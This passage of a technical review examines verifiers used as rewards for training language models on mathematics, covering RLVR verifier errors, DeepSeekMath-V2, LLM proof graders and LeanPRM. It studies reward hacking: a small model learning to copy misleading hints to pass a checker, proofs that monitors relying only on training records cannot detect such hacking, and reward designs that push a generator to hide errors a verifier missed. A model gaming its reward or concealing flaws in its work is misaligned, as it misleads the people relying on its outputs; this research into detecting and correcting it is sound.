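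The comparison also favoured GPT-OSS-120B because it is far larger than general-verifier, which has 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-OSS-120B had also written the Principia problems and supplied the reference answers by majority vote over eight attempts, so it was judging against its own answers. The disputed cases provide better evidence for general-purpose models. In those cases, Qwen3-4B agreed with the annotators 92.3% of the time, compared with 88.7% for CompassVerifier-7B, a larger model fine-tuned for the task.

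### When correctness falls as reward rises

Rad and colleagues assume that every wrong response has the same chance of acceptance, so their theory does not cover a model that learns which wrong responses get through. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this case. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) In their theory, the verifier accepts every correct response and also a fixed set of wrong ones, which they call hacks. Three quantities describe the model at any point in training:

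- **p** is the probability that the verifier accepts a response. It equals the average reward.
- **q** is the hacked share, the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong.
- **p_G** = p(1 − q) is the probability of a correct response.

Write ṗ and q̇ for the rates at which p and q change. The product rule gives the rate of change of p_G as (1 − q)ṗ − pq̇. Training on the reward pushes p up, so correctness falls while reward rises when

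pq̇ > (1 − q)ṗ.

The right side is the gain in correctness from the verifier accepting more responses, and the left side is the loss from more of the accepted responses being wrong. Suppose p rises from 0.60 to 0.61 while q rises from 0.30 to 0.32. The gain is 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007 and the loss is 0.60 × 0.02 = 0.012. The average reward rises by one percentage point, but the probability of a correct response falls by about half a point.

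Rad and colleagues' rule would not predict this fall, because the verifier here accepts all correct responses and only some wrong ones.

Moya and colleagues also work out when the hacked share grows. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the average directions in which to change the model's parameters to make correct, hacked and rejected responses more likely. Then q grows when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

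The second term is never negative. It arises because hacks are rewarded too, and for given directions it grows with their share, so hacking can lead to more hacking. The first term can have either sign. It is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones favour hacks even more. If it is negative and large enough, the hacked share shrinks.

In simulations with a simple model, correctness rose along with the reward when the initial hacked share was 0.1, rose and then fell when it was 0.3, and fell throughout when it was 0.5.

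Moya and colleagues then tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a task of replacing digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that ended in the right two digits but was wrong before them, so copying the hint earned the reward. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Hacking was unusually easy in this set-up because the model had already been trained on a mixture of examples, 30% of which were hacks. The result confirms that the mechanism works but does not show how common it is.

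### What the training record cannot reveal

The theory also shows limits on what a developer can learn from the prompts, responses and verdicts recorded during training. Suppose the same verifier accepts only correct responses in one case but also accepts some wrong ones in another. Because it gives identical rewards in both, training proceeds identically and leaves the same record. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can distinguish the two cases using that record alone, and that no automatic correction based on it can guarantee fewer hacks without also losing correct responses.

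This applies only to a monitor with no independent knowledge of what is correct. A person who knows mathematics can read the responses and spot the errors. Huang and colleagues could detect the collapse because they also had GPT-4o check the answers.

Moya and colleagues use such second opinions to correct training. A trusted source labels some or all of the accepted responses, and the algorithm makes the known hacks less likely. It also removes any part of this adjustment that would change the overall acceptance rate, so the probability taken from hacks goes to correct responses. In the digit task, this raised correctness to 97.2% when the source labelled every accepted response and to 95.2% when it labelled a quarter of them.

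Occasional access to a correct verifier may help less if training simply alternates between it and a faulty one. Gupta and Joshi summarise an experiment by Egashira and colleagues that tested this. When training would otherwise have plateaued, using a correct verifier every ten steps was enough to reduce the problem to a delay. Preventing a collapse required using one every two steps.

### A preregistered test of natural errors

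In the digit task and the toy arithmetic task, researchers had planted the verifier's errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* instead studies errors that were already present in a widely used set of programming tests. The experiment was preregistered, with its main hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. The tasks come from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 tests per problem and catches many wrong programs that the original tests accept.

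The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 tasks for 400 steps. Five runs used the original tests as the reward and five used the additional MBPP+ tests. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but on new problems the models trained with the stricter tests were ahead by only 0.2 points. The upper confidence bound on this gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point margin set in advance. This rules out a large average loss from using the original tests under these conditions, but five runs per group were too few to detect a small one reliably.

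A review of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests found that 47.6% contained genuine errors. Most of the rest failed for other reasons, such as mistakes in the stricter tests.

Of the programs rewarded in the first quarter of training, 14.5% failed the stricter tests, compared with 15.2% in the last quarter, which is no clear change. In Moya and colleagues' notation, q̇ was close to zero, so a rising acceptance rate meant rising correctness. Untrained models already made the same mistakes on the same tasks. Each mistake earned a reward only on its own task, unlike the meaningless responses that fooled the fine-tuned mathematics verifier.

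A check that takes little compute, run before training, predicted which tasks would have errors. It sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. On tasks where this check found a problem, 45.9% of the programs rewarded in training failed the stricter tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

Two other model families gave similar results for the rewards given in training. A preregistered follow-up doubled the training to 800 steps in both families and again found no increase in the errors, although in one family it could easily have missed a rise of about four percentage points. All the models had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, and the tasks were short, so larger models on longer tasks may behave differently.

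## DeepSeekMath-V2: a learned verifier as the reward for written proofs

Answer verifiers can't grade a problem that asks only for a proof, and Lean can't check a proof written in prose. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek instead trained a language model, DeepSeekMath-V2, to write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, using a learned judge's score as the reward. It is the most prominent published system of this kind.

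The verifier, which is the judge in DeepSeekMath-V2, reads the problem and the proof but gets no reference solution. Shao and colleagues chose this design because they want the verifier to work on open problems, which have no known solution.

### Training the verifier and checking its criticisms

The starting data came from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, where Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems that call for proofs. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs and revised them over several rounds, because its first attempts were short and full of errors. Mathematical experts then graded a random sample on a three-level scale:

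- **1:** the proof is complete and rigorous, with every step justified.
- **0.5:** the overall logic is sound, but there are minor errors or missing details.
- **0:** the proof has a fatal error or a critical gap.

The verifier writes an analysis that lists the proof's faults and ends with a score. If the experts gave the proof s and the verifier gives it s′, the verifier's reward is

R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|),

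where R_format is 1 if the output has the required layout and 0 if not. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the experts marked 0 therefore earns 0.5.

This reward depends only on the score, not the list of faults. A verifier could correctly give a bad proof a 0, cite faults that don't exist, and still get full reward. To prevent this, experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses, checking whether the faults were real and whether they justified the score. Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, R_meta.

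The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as graded by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. Some of the improvement in quality may be reward hacking, because the verifier had just been trained to raise the meta-verifier's grades.

### Rewarding the proof and the self-assessment

The proof writer, or generator, first trained on the verifier's score alone. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore added a reward for accurate self-assessment. The generator writes a proof Y and then an analysis Z of that proof, in the verifier's format, with its own score s′. The verifier gives the proof a score s and also grades the analysis. The full reward is

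R = R_format × (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z),

where R_Y = s and R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta(Z).

The table works out the reward for several cases, assuming that the layout is correct and the analysis gets full marks from the meta-check.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
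| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A failed proof receives a reward of 0.24 if the generator's self-assessment is accurate and 0 if it rates the proof as correct. The generator gets the highest reward by finding and fixing errors before it finishes.

But the verifier's score s may be wrong, and the formula still rewards the self-assessment for matching it. Suppose the verifier misses an error and gives the proof a 1. The reward is then 0.76 if the self-assessment correctly identifies the error and scores the proof 0, and 1.00 if it overlooks the error.

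### Labelling new proofs with more computation

As the generator improves, its errors become subtler and the verifier needs new training examples. Expert grading is slow, so Shao and colleagues automated it:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the meta-check runs m times. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of the checks confirm it.
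3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis reports a fault that survives the check, the label is 1. In the remaining cases, the proof is discarded or goes to an expert.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they don't give an agreement rate.

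Running the verifier repeatedly helps when it catches an error some of the time. If each analysis has an independent 10% chance of finding a certain error, 64 analyses will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if the verifier never detects that kind of error, 64 analyses are no better than one. The meta-check examines only the faults that an analysis reports, so it can remove false alarms but can't find missed errors. A proof with an undetected error therefore gets the label 1 and goes back into the verifier's training data as a correct proof.

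### Competition results and who graded them

For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues ran a long search in which a single model both wrote and verified the proofs. The search began with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof. In each round, the model took the 64 best-scoring proofs, paired each with eight of its analyses, and wrote a revised proof from every pair. The search ended after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passed all 64 analyses.

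DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), earning 83.3% of the points. It solved four of the six problems from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and received partial credit on another. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, compared with 90 for the best human.

Mathematical experts graded these proofs, but Shao and colleagues do not identify the graders or say whether they were independent of DeepSeek. Google DeepMind's (2025) result for Gemini Deep Think, which also wrote its proofs in ordinary language, is better supported because the president of the IMO confirmed its score of 35 out of 42 on the same problems.

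Every problem that DeepSeekMath-V2 fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 analyses. On the problems it did not fully solve, the model usually identified the real faults in its own work. This is good evidence that the verifier can judge competition proofs, although it covers only 24 problems. Some of the system's other results are weaker evidence because the verifier did the scoring. One of these is a comparison on 91 easier problems, in which DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

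*RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that dots-note-3.0, from the Chinese social media company RedNote, scored 42 out of 42 at the IMO in July 2026. Huawei also announced a perfect score, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), and RedNote said it had sent its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. The scores don't show whether a learned verifier helped to train either system.

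Research problems were harder. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, describes the June 2026 round of First Proof, in which mathematicians set ten problems and paid experts graded the answers. The best system solved six or seven. It was built around ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and could consult several other companies' models when stuck. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro alone solved four or five. The totals are uncertain because some proofs had flaws on the border between minor and serious. The scores are probably out of date, since these were the public models of the time. Language models were already checking each other's work inside these systems, but the organisers still needed two days of expert grading to establish which proofs were right.

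### How closely model graders match experts

The DeepSeek results don't include an error rate for the verifier on new proofs. Studies of other graders give a better idea of how often such judges are wrong and what makes them more accurate.

Ma and colleagues, whose learned grader came close to human performance at choosing the best of 16 proofs, also tested how much extra information helps a grader. Their data set, ProofBench, contains the 435 expert-graded proofs described earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem based on known solutions, and the experts used it as a guide. The table shows how well OpenAI's o3 graded on the scale from 0 to 7, and the last row gives the results for ProofGrader, their best grader.

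| Information given to o3 | Average error | Average overscoring |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 1.68 | +0.92 |
| Also a reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 |
| Also a marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 |
| Also both | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| Both, median of five gradings | 0.93 | +0.01 |

Without the extra information, o3 overscored the worst proofs the most, giving those worth 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too many. This is bad for a training reward because it narrows the difference in score between good and bad attempts. DeepSeek's verifier also receives only the problem and the proof, but unlike o3, it was trained specifically to grade proofs.

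The graders in this study also made their largest errors on proofs from their own model family. Gemini 2.5 Pro overscored its own proofs by 1.42 points but was nearly unbiased on o3's. However, o3 was slightly too harsh on its own proofs. These results are still a reason for caution about DeepSeekMath-V2, because each round's generator starts as a copy of the verifier and the two may miss the same errors.

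*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) covers university mathematics rather than competition problems. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems at advanced undergraduate or early graduate level. Forty-eight experts with doctoral-level training spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs. Seven general-purpose models then graded the same proofs, and a proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1. The table shows results for the experts and three of these models.

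| Grader | Share of all proofs passed | Share of the experts' failed proofs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

DeepSeek-V3 passed almost the same share of proofs as the experts, partly because its errors cancelled out. It passed 39.6% of the proofs the experts failed and failed 12.3% of those they passed. GPT-5.2 Pro matched the experts most closely overall, but the published rates imply that the experts had failed about one in six of the proofs it passed. If only a tenth of the proofs had been sound, as might happen on harder problems, the same error rates would make nearly four in five of its passes wrong.

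The errors also varied by field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 too high on average. In complex analysis, several judges scored proofs lower than the experts did, apparently because they penalised proofs for omitting steps that a specialist would leave out. Two of the models gave somewhat higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting.

Gonzalez and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter marking scheme, written for a specific course. The correlation between its grades and the experts' barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67. This is compatible with Ma and colleagues' results, because they compared grading with and without a marking scheme, while GPT-5.2 Pro had one in both cases. A marking scheme seems to help a lot, but making it more detailed may not.

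### Using marking schemes as a reward

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an imperfect grader can be used to train a model. They produced marking schemes for about 5,000 olympiad problems with Ma and colleagues' method, this time using Gemini 3 Pro, and used a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, as the judge.

Training uses only each attempt's score relative to the group's average, so a judge that scores every attempt one point too high does no harm. On 438 human-graded solutions, the judge's error in these relative scores averaged 1.21 points with a strict grading prompt and 1.56 with a simple one.

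QED-Nano has 4 billion parameters. It was first trained to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, which has 685 billion, and then trained with the judge's score as its reward. In the table, Gemini 3 Pro graded the two proof benchmarks, while the IMO-AnswerBench scores come from comparing final answers with known ones. All figures are percentages.

| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
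|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After training on the judge's score | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| Same model, with a long search | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 57.9 | 60.6 | 75.8 |

The 10-point gain on IMO-AnswerBench is the most convincing result here, because the model had not trained on problems that ask only for an answer and could not have raised this score by writing proofs that merely look good to a judge. On IMO-ProofBench, however, training on the judge's score barely improved the model's score on a single attempt.

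An experienced human evaluator read a sample of the proofs and found no clear reward hacking. The evaluator mostly agreed with Gemini 3 Pro's grades, which were occasionally a little high. The one large disagreement was over a long computation for an IMO 2025 problem. The evaluator rejected the computation because it had an algebraic error and too many gaps.

Yang and colleagues trained a verifier, Proof-RM, without marking schemes. It learned from the 21,000 machine-labelled proofs described earlier, and it reads a proof, reasons about it at length and answers true or false. Training was unstable at first. Accuracy dropped sharply, and the verifier's reasoning became repetitive and incoherent. Yang and colleagues suspect that bad reasoning often reached the right verdict by luck, so the reward reinforced it. DeepSeek's meta-verifier addresses a similar weakness, but Yang and colleagues used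 a more limited check, in which a language model judged whether the reasoning was fluent but not whether the faults it identified were real. They also changed how much weight long outputs got in training. With both changes, accuracy kept improving for over 300 training steps, and Proof-RM judged proofs better than several leading general-purpose models.

### Self-play against a judge with no reference answer

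Several of these systems use language models to check other language models, assuming that if one model misses an error, the others will catch it. Zhou (2026) tested this assumption in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* on school-level word problems, where an answer can be checked simply by comparing it with the known one.

Zhou had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer each question several times, judge its own answers without seeing the correct one, and then train on those verdicts. Zhou restricted the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the known one, the acceptance rate was not inflated in this way.

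After training, judges that had played no part in it also accepted more of the wrong answers. The share accepted by Google's Gemma-3-12B rose from 76% to 92%, and the share accepted by the larger Qwen3-14B rose from 57% to 77%. For a panel of three model families that had to agree, the share rose from 44% to 55%. When the panel itself was used as the reward, the share it accepted rose more, from 41% before training to 73% after.

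A short calculation shows why hard problems are the most exposed. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and r the share of correct answers that it rejects. The gap between the acceptance rate and the true accuracy is

(1 − a)f − ar,

which can never exceed 1 − a. With 20% accuracy the gap could reach 80 points, and it reached 74. When Zhou let the model reason normally, its initial accuracy was 84% and the gap was only about 9 points.

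The fix was to make the judge write its own answer before assessing the candidate's. In a smaller test, this cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to about 1%. Used as a training reward, a judge that solved the problem without seeing the candidate's answer accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. But this works only if the judge can solve the problem and the answers can be compared exactly. Two correct proofs of a theorem can be very different, so a judge can't check a proof by comparing it with a proof it wrote itself.

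Zhou's judges also differ from DeepSeek's verifier in ways that favour DeepSeek. They graded short answers with little reasoning, were not trained on expert grades, and were not updated with new examples as the model they judged improved. The experiment still shows that agreement among judges can be weak evidence after a model is trained against one of them, and DeepSeek's automatic labels rely on agreement among repeated runs of a single verifier. This doesn't show that DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs are wrong.

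### Where the evidence supports a learned verifier

The main argument for this approach is that DeepSeek's verifier accepts problems in ordinary language, including those from fields for which Mathlib lacks the definitions. This avoids errors from translating problems into a formal language. Google DeepMind notes that in 2024 experts had to translate IMO problems into formal languages such as Lean for its systems, which then took two to three days to solve them. A year later, its model worked in ordinary language throughout. A learned verifier can also describe a fault in words that a generator can use to repair it, and the gains from revision in DeepSeekMath-V2 depend on these descriptions.

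The main objection is that nothing outside the system catches the verifier's mistakes. If the verifier consistently accepts a certain kind of bad argument, the generator can learn to produce it. The self-assessment reward then discourages the generator from reporting the error, and the automatic labels confirm the argument as correct. Moya and colleagues' result that training records alone can't reveal such errors applies here too. Experts can find them by reading the proofs, but difficult proofs take hours to check.

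For competition problems, the evidence favours the learned verifier. Experts confirmed most of DeepSeekMath-V2's solutions, and QED-Nano improved on a test with known answers. Competition problems have short proofs and published solutions, so marking schemes are available and outsiders can check the results. Answer verifiers of the kind in the previous section have collapsed in training, but neither project reported a similar collapse in the generator.

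The evidence is much weaker for university and research mathematics. Even the best judge in QEDBench passed more than a third of the proofs that experts failed, although no model had been trained to exploit it. Newer judges, or ones trained on such proofs, may do better. Until someone measures their errors against expert grades, a learned verifier at this level is more useful for finding faults and choosing which proofs to read first than for certifying proofs as correct. A formal checker could supply some of the missing outside evidence, and *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean in this way to train verifiers of written proofs.

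## LeanPRM: using Lean to label the steps of written proofs

DeepSeek's verifier eventually learned from labels it had produced itself. *LeanPRM*, published in October 2026, gets its labels from Lean instead. A language model writes each step of a proof in both English and Lean. Lean checks the formal version, and the result becomes the label for the English version.

The LeanPRM team then trains a process reward model on the English sentences and their labels. This model takes no Lean code as input, so it can score proofs that nobody has formalized. But the labels are reliable only if a failure in the code means the English is wrong too. To test this, the team had a learned judge reread some of the proofs without the labels.

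### Writing each step twice

The procedure has three stages:

1. Claude Sonnet 5 (or, for an earlier part of the data, Claude Opus 4.8) receives a theorem and writes a proof in numbered steps. Each step pairs a sentence of ordinary mathematics with a line of Lean that should carry it out.
2. Lean runs the code and reports any errors.
3. A second model reads the proof and Lean's messages and decides what they mean for the English version.

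Claude never sees Lean's output. If it did, it would repair its mistakes or give up, and few natural errors would be left to label.

When Lean accepts the code, the second model only checks whether the English and the code express the same mathematics. If they do, every step gets the label "correct". When Lean rejects the code, the second model decides whether the mathematics or the encoding is at fault. It has one chance to fix a mechanical problem, such as a missing bracket or a renamed theorem, and the repair counts only if Lean then accepts the proof. Otherwise, the steps before the first failure get the label "correct", and the failing step and all later ones get "incorrect".

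The second model also sorts each failure into one of ten classes. Six cover mathematical errors, such as a missing case or an unjustified assumption, and four cover encoding failures, such as a command that can't close its goal.

The team started with about 17,800 theorems and produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps, without human labelling. Lean and the second model passed 6,370 proofs and found an error in the other 4,264. The two main sources of theorems differ greatly in difficulty. About 75% of the proofs from one contain an error, compared with 6% from the other, so a model could do well just by recognising the source. To prevent this, the team repeated whichever kind of proof, correct or flawed, was rarer within each source during training.

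### Rewarding correct labels

The model in training reads a theorem and its proof, reasons about them, and labels every step and the proof as a whole. Its reward is

r = 0.7 × R_step + 0.3 × V,

where V is 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 if not. For a proof with an error, R_step = R_c × R_i. Here R_c is the share of the correct steps that the model labels correct, and R_i is the share of the incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. For a proof without errors, R_step is 1 if the model accepts every step and 0 otherwise.

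In one six-step proof from the corpus, step 5 asserts without justification that two elements of a group commute. Steps 1 to 4 are therefore labeled "correct", and steps 5 and 6 "incorrect". *LeanPRM* calculates the reward for a model that flags only step 6. The model accepts all four correct steps and flags one of the two incorrect ones, so R_step = 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Its overall verdict is also right, so its reward is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. The table compares this reward with those for other possible answers.

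| Steps the model flags | R_c | R_i | V | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.825 |
| 6 only | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 |
| All six | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

Because the formula multiplies the two shares, a model gains little by giving every step the same label. But multiplying also means that wrong labels can badly distort the reward. If steps 5 and 6 were in fact sound, a model that rightly accepted the whole proof would get nothing, and one that wrongly rejected both steps would get full reward.

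### What the blind audit found

The team used Claude Opus 5 to check the labels. In the first audit, it read 100 proofs and named the first incorrect step in each, if there was one. It gave a usable answer for 99.

| Label from Lean and the second model | Proofs | Opus 5 found an error | Opus 5 found no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52 | 1 | 51 |
| Incorrect | 47 | 27 | 20 |

The two judges almost always agreed about the proofs that Lean had accepted. Opus 5 found nothing wrong in 20 of the 47 proofs labelled incorrect (43%). A difference in this direction is expected, because Lean code can fail even when the written argument is sound.

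The second audit looked at where the disagreements came from. Opus 5 reviewed 30 flagged steps from each of six classes. It saw one flagged step at a time, with the steps before it, and decided whether the claim was true and adequately justified.

| Class of the first failure | Steps judged sound |
|---|---|
| Encoding: rewriting in the wrong direction | 28 of 30 |
| Encoding: misapplied library theorem | 26 of 30 |
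| Encoding: other | 26 of 30 |
| Encoding: misused automation | 23 of 30 |
| Mathematics: unjustified assumption | 13 of 30 |
| Mathematics: invalid inequality bound | 13 of 30 |

Opus 5 judged 77% to 93% of the steps in the encoding classes to be sound. One example comes from a proof that if d divides n, then 2^d − 1 divides 2^n − 1. The proof uses the well-known fact that x − y divides x^m − y^m. Lean rejected the step because the code named the library theorem in a form that the installed version of Mathlib didn't accept. The second model could have repaired the error as a renamed theorem, but it recorded it as a misapplied one.

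The team therefore removed every proof whose first failure was in an encoding class, a total of 2,373 proofs, or 35.8% of those labelled incorrect. The team also replaced 30 of the 100 incorrect proofs in LeanPRM-Bench, a set of 200 proofs reserved for testing, because they had encoding failures.

### The noise that remains

The filter leaves the mathematical classes untouched, although Opus 5 judged 43% of the flagged steps in the two largest classes to be sound. These two classes make up about half of the remaining incorrect proofs. If the 43% rate holds throughout them, Opus 5 would dispute the flagged step in over 900 proofs, more than a fifth of all the incorrect proofs in the corpus. This estimate is based on only 60 steps, and the other four mathematical classes were not audited this way.

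A disputed label may still be correct. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined a weaker judge's errors and found that language models often accept claims that need more support. In one case, the judge accepted a step that claimed an equality held in general, though the proof showed it for only one value. Opus 5 may have been similarly lenient with proofs by other Claude models. But its instructions said that a proof checker had flagged the step it was judging, which should have made it more suspicious. The team didn't have people settle the disputed cases, so the audit measures disagreement and can't give an error rate for either side.

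At least one label in LeanPRM-Bench looks wrong. It belongs to a proof that among any 1,985 distinct whole numbers whose prime factors are all below 26, there are four whose product is a fourth power. The proof sorts the numbers by whether each of the nine primes below 26 occurs an odd or even number of times, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns. The product of any two numbers with the same pattern is a perfect square.

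Step 5 states that any n of these numbers contain at least (n − 512)/2 separate pairs with matching patterns. As long as more than 512 numbers remain, two of them must match, so the proof sets that pair aside and repeats the argument with the rest. Lean rejected the code for this step, and the second model labeled it an unjustified assumption.

The English argument for step 5 appears complete, because each pair uses up two numbers and adds one to the count. The gap seems to be in step 6, which counts the pairs by the square roots of their products. Different pairs can have the same root. For example, 1 × 16 and 2 × 8 both equal 4², so there may be fewer roots than pairs. The Lean code already counts roots in step 5, which may be why it failed there.

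Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both first flagged an error at step 6. The benchmark scores that answer as wrong and the answer of a LeanPRM-trained model, which flagged step 5, as correct.

This is one of 26 proofs in LeanPRM-Bench that all four commercial models in the test mislabelled. Another stops before reaching its conclusion. The commercial models accepted all 19 steps, but Lean correctly rejected the proof. The project's rule is to place the error at the final step of an unfinished proof, so the label marks that step as wrong, even though it only introduces a name for a sum. A model could therefore assess the mathematics correctly and still lose credit for not following the rule.

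The team removed incorrect proofs that announced their own errors with phrases such as "does not follow", because a model could learn the phrases instead of the mathematics. At least one similar case remains in the corpus, in which Claude had to find arbitrarily large numbers with a certain property, tried the number 1, and called the step "the weak point of this attempted construction". The team also didn't screen Claude's code for `sorry`, and one training proof labelled correct contains it.

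### Lean's labels against human labels

The team compared Lean's labels with PRM800K, the best-known set of human step labels. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built it in *Let's Verify Step by Step* by having people mark each step of solutions to short-answer competition problems as positive, neutral or negative. A positive step had to be correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and to make progress towards the solution. A neutral step met the first three conditions but made no progress, and any other step was negative.

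The training set has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, and in most of the data, labelling stopped at the first negative step. Labellers first had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of a set of test questions, so human labels contain errors too.

The LeanPRM team trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each set, with the same method and 500 updates. A third copy trained on solving problems, to test whether practice at mathematics alone produces a good judge. Besides LeanPRM-Bench, the team used four outside benchmarks:

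- Hard2Verify has 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems, with expert labels on every step.
- ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the first error.
- PRMBench has 6,216 test cases, with errors that a language model inserted.
- IMO-GradingBench has about 1,000 olympiad proofs with human grades.

In the table, a model gets credit on LeanPRM-Bench only if it labels every step of a proof correctly. On ProcessBench and PRMBench, it has to find the first error. The Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench scores are the average of the model's accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on incorrect ones, so guessing would give 50%.

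| Model | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Trained to solve problems | 48.3 | 33.6 | 71.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Trained on LeanPRM | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, prompted | 78.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 85.4 |

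The model trained on LeanPRM beat the one trained on PRM800K on four of the five benchmarks. The 14-point lead on LeanPRM-Bench is the least informative, because that benchmark was made with the same procedure and Claude models as the training data. The leads of more than nine points on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are better evidence, because people graded those proofs. Training on problem solving didn't help.

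Lean's labels seem to be useful despite their noise, but they don't make a small model an expert. The trained 4-billion-parameter model beat Claude Sonnet 5 on LeanPRM-Bench, where Sonnet scored 71.7, but was 14 points behind it on IMO-GradingBench. This suggests that part of the trained model's LeanPRM-Bench score comes from having learned the project's labelling rules. An 8-billion-parameter model with the same training scored 75.0 on LeanPRM-Bench, almost the same as the 4-billion-parameter one.

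### Why ProcessBench is the exception

On ProcessBench, training on PRM800K raised the score by almost nine points, while training on LeanPRM barely changed it. *LeanPRM* suggests the main reason is a different rule for missing justifications.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. In Lean, a step fails whenever the code doesn't establish its claim, and so does every step after it. Suppose step 3 of a solution is true but has a harmless gap in its justification, and step 6 is false. A model trained on Lean's labels should flag step 3, but the right answer in ProcessBench is step 6, so the model gets no credit. If step 6 were also true, ProcessBench would treat the whole solution as correct.

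The way Zheng and colleagues chose their cases may widen the difference. They kept a solution only if three of at most five experts agreed on the first error. They discarded about 30% of solutions, probably including many where the experts disagreed about how much justification a step needed.

The results on Hard2Verify, where the LeanPRM-trained model was well ahead, fit this explanation. Pandit and colleagues told their experts to reject unfounded leaps and every step that depends on one, which is close to LeanPRM's rule. In a longer training run on LeanPRM data, the number of ProcessBench flags that came before the first error marked by the experts rose from 158 to 379. However, the training data changed during that run, and the team hasn't checked whether the early flags point to real gaps.

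The early flags could also come from label noise. If many of the steps that Lean rejected were adequately justified, the model has learned to reject good steps, which ProcessBench would penalise. Experts could review the early flags to distinguish between the two explanations.

PRM800K also has an advantage on this benchmark, because its solutions resemble those in ProcessBench and some of the problems may be the same. Lightman and colleagues included 4,500 problems from the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, in PRM800K, and ProcessBench takes 1,000 of its 3,400 solutions from that test set. When Zheng and colleagues trained their own model on PRM800K, they removed the shared problems, but *LeanPRM* doesn't report doing so. Overlap is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The ProcessBench score is the average of four subsets, so an advantage confined to MATH would have to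 be about 32 points to produce the overall difference of 8.1.

### Choosing among 16 proofs

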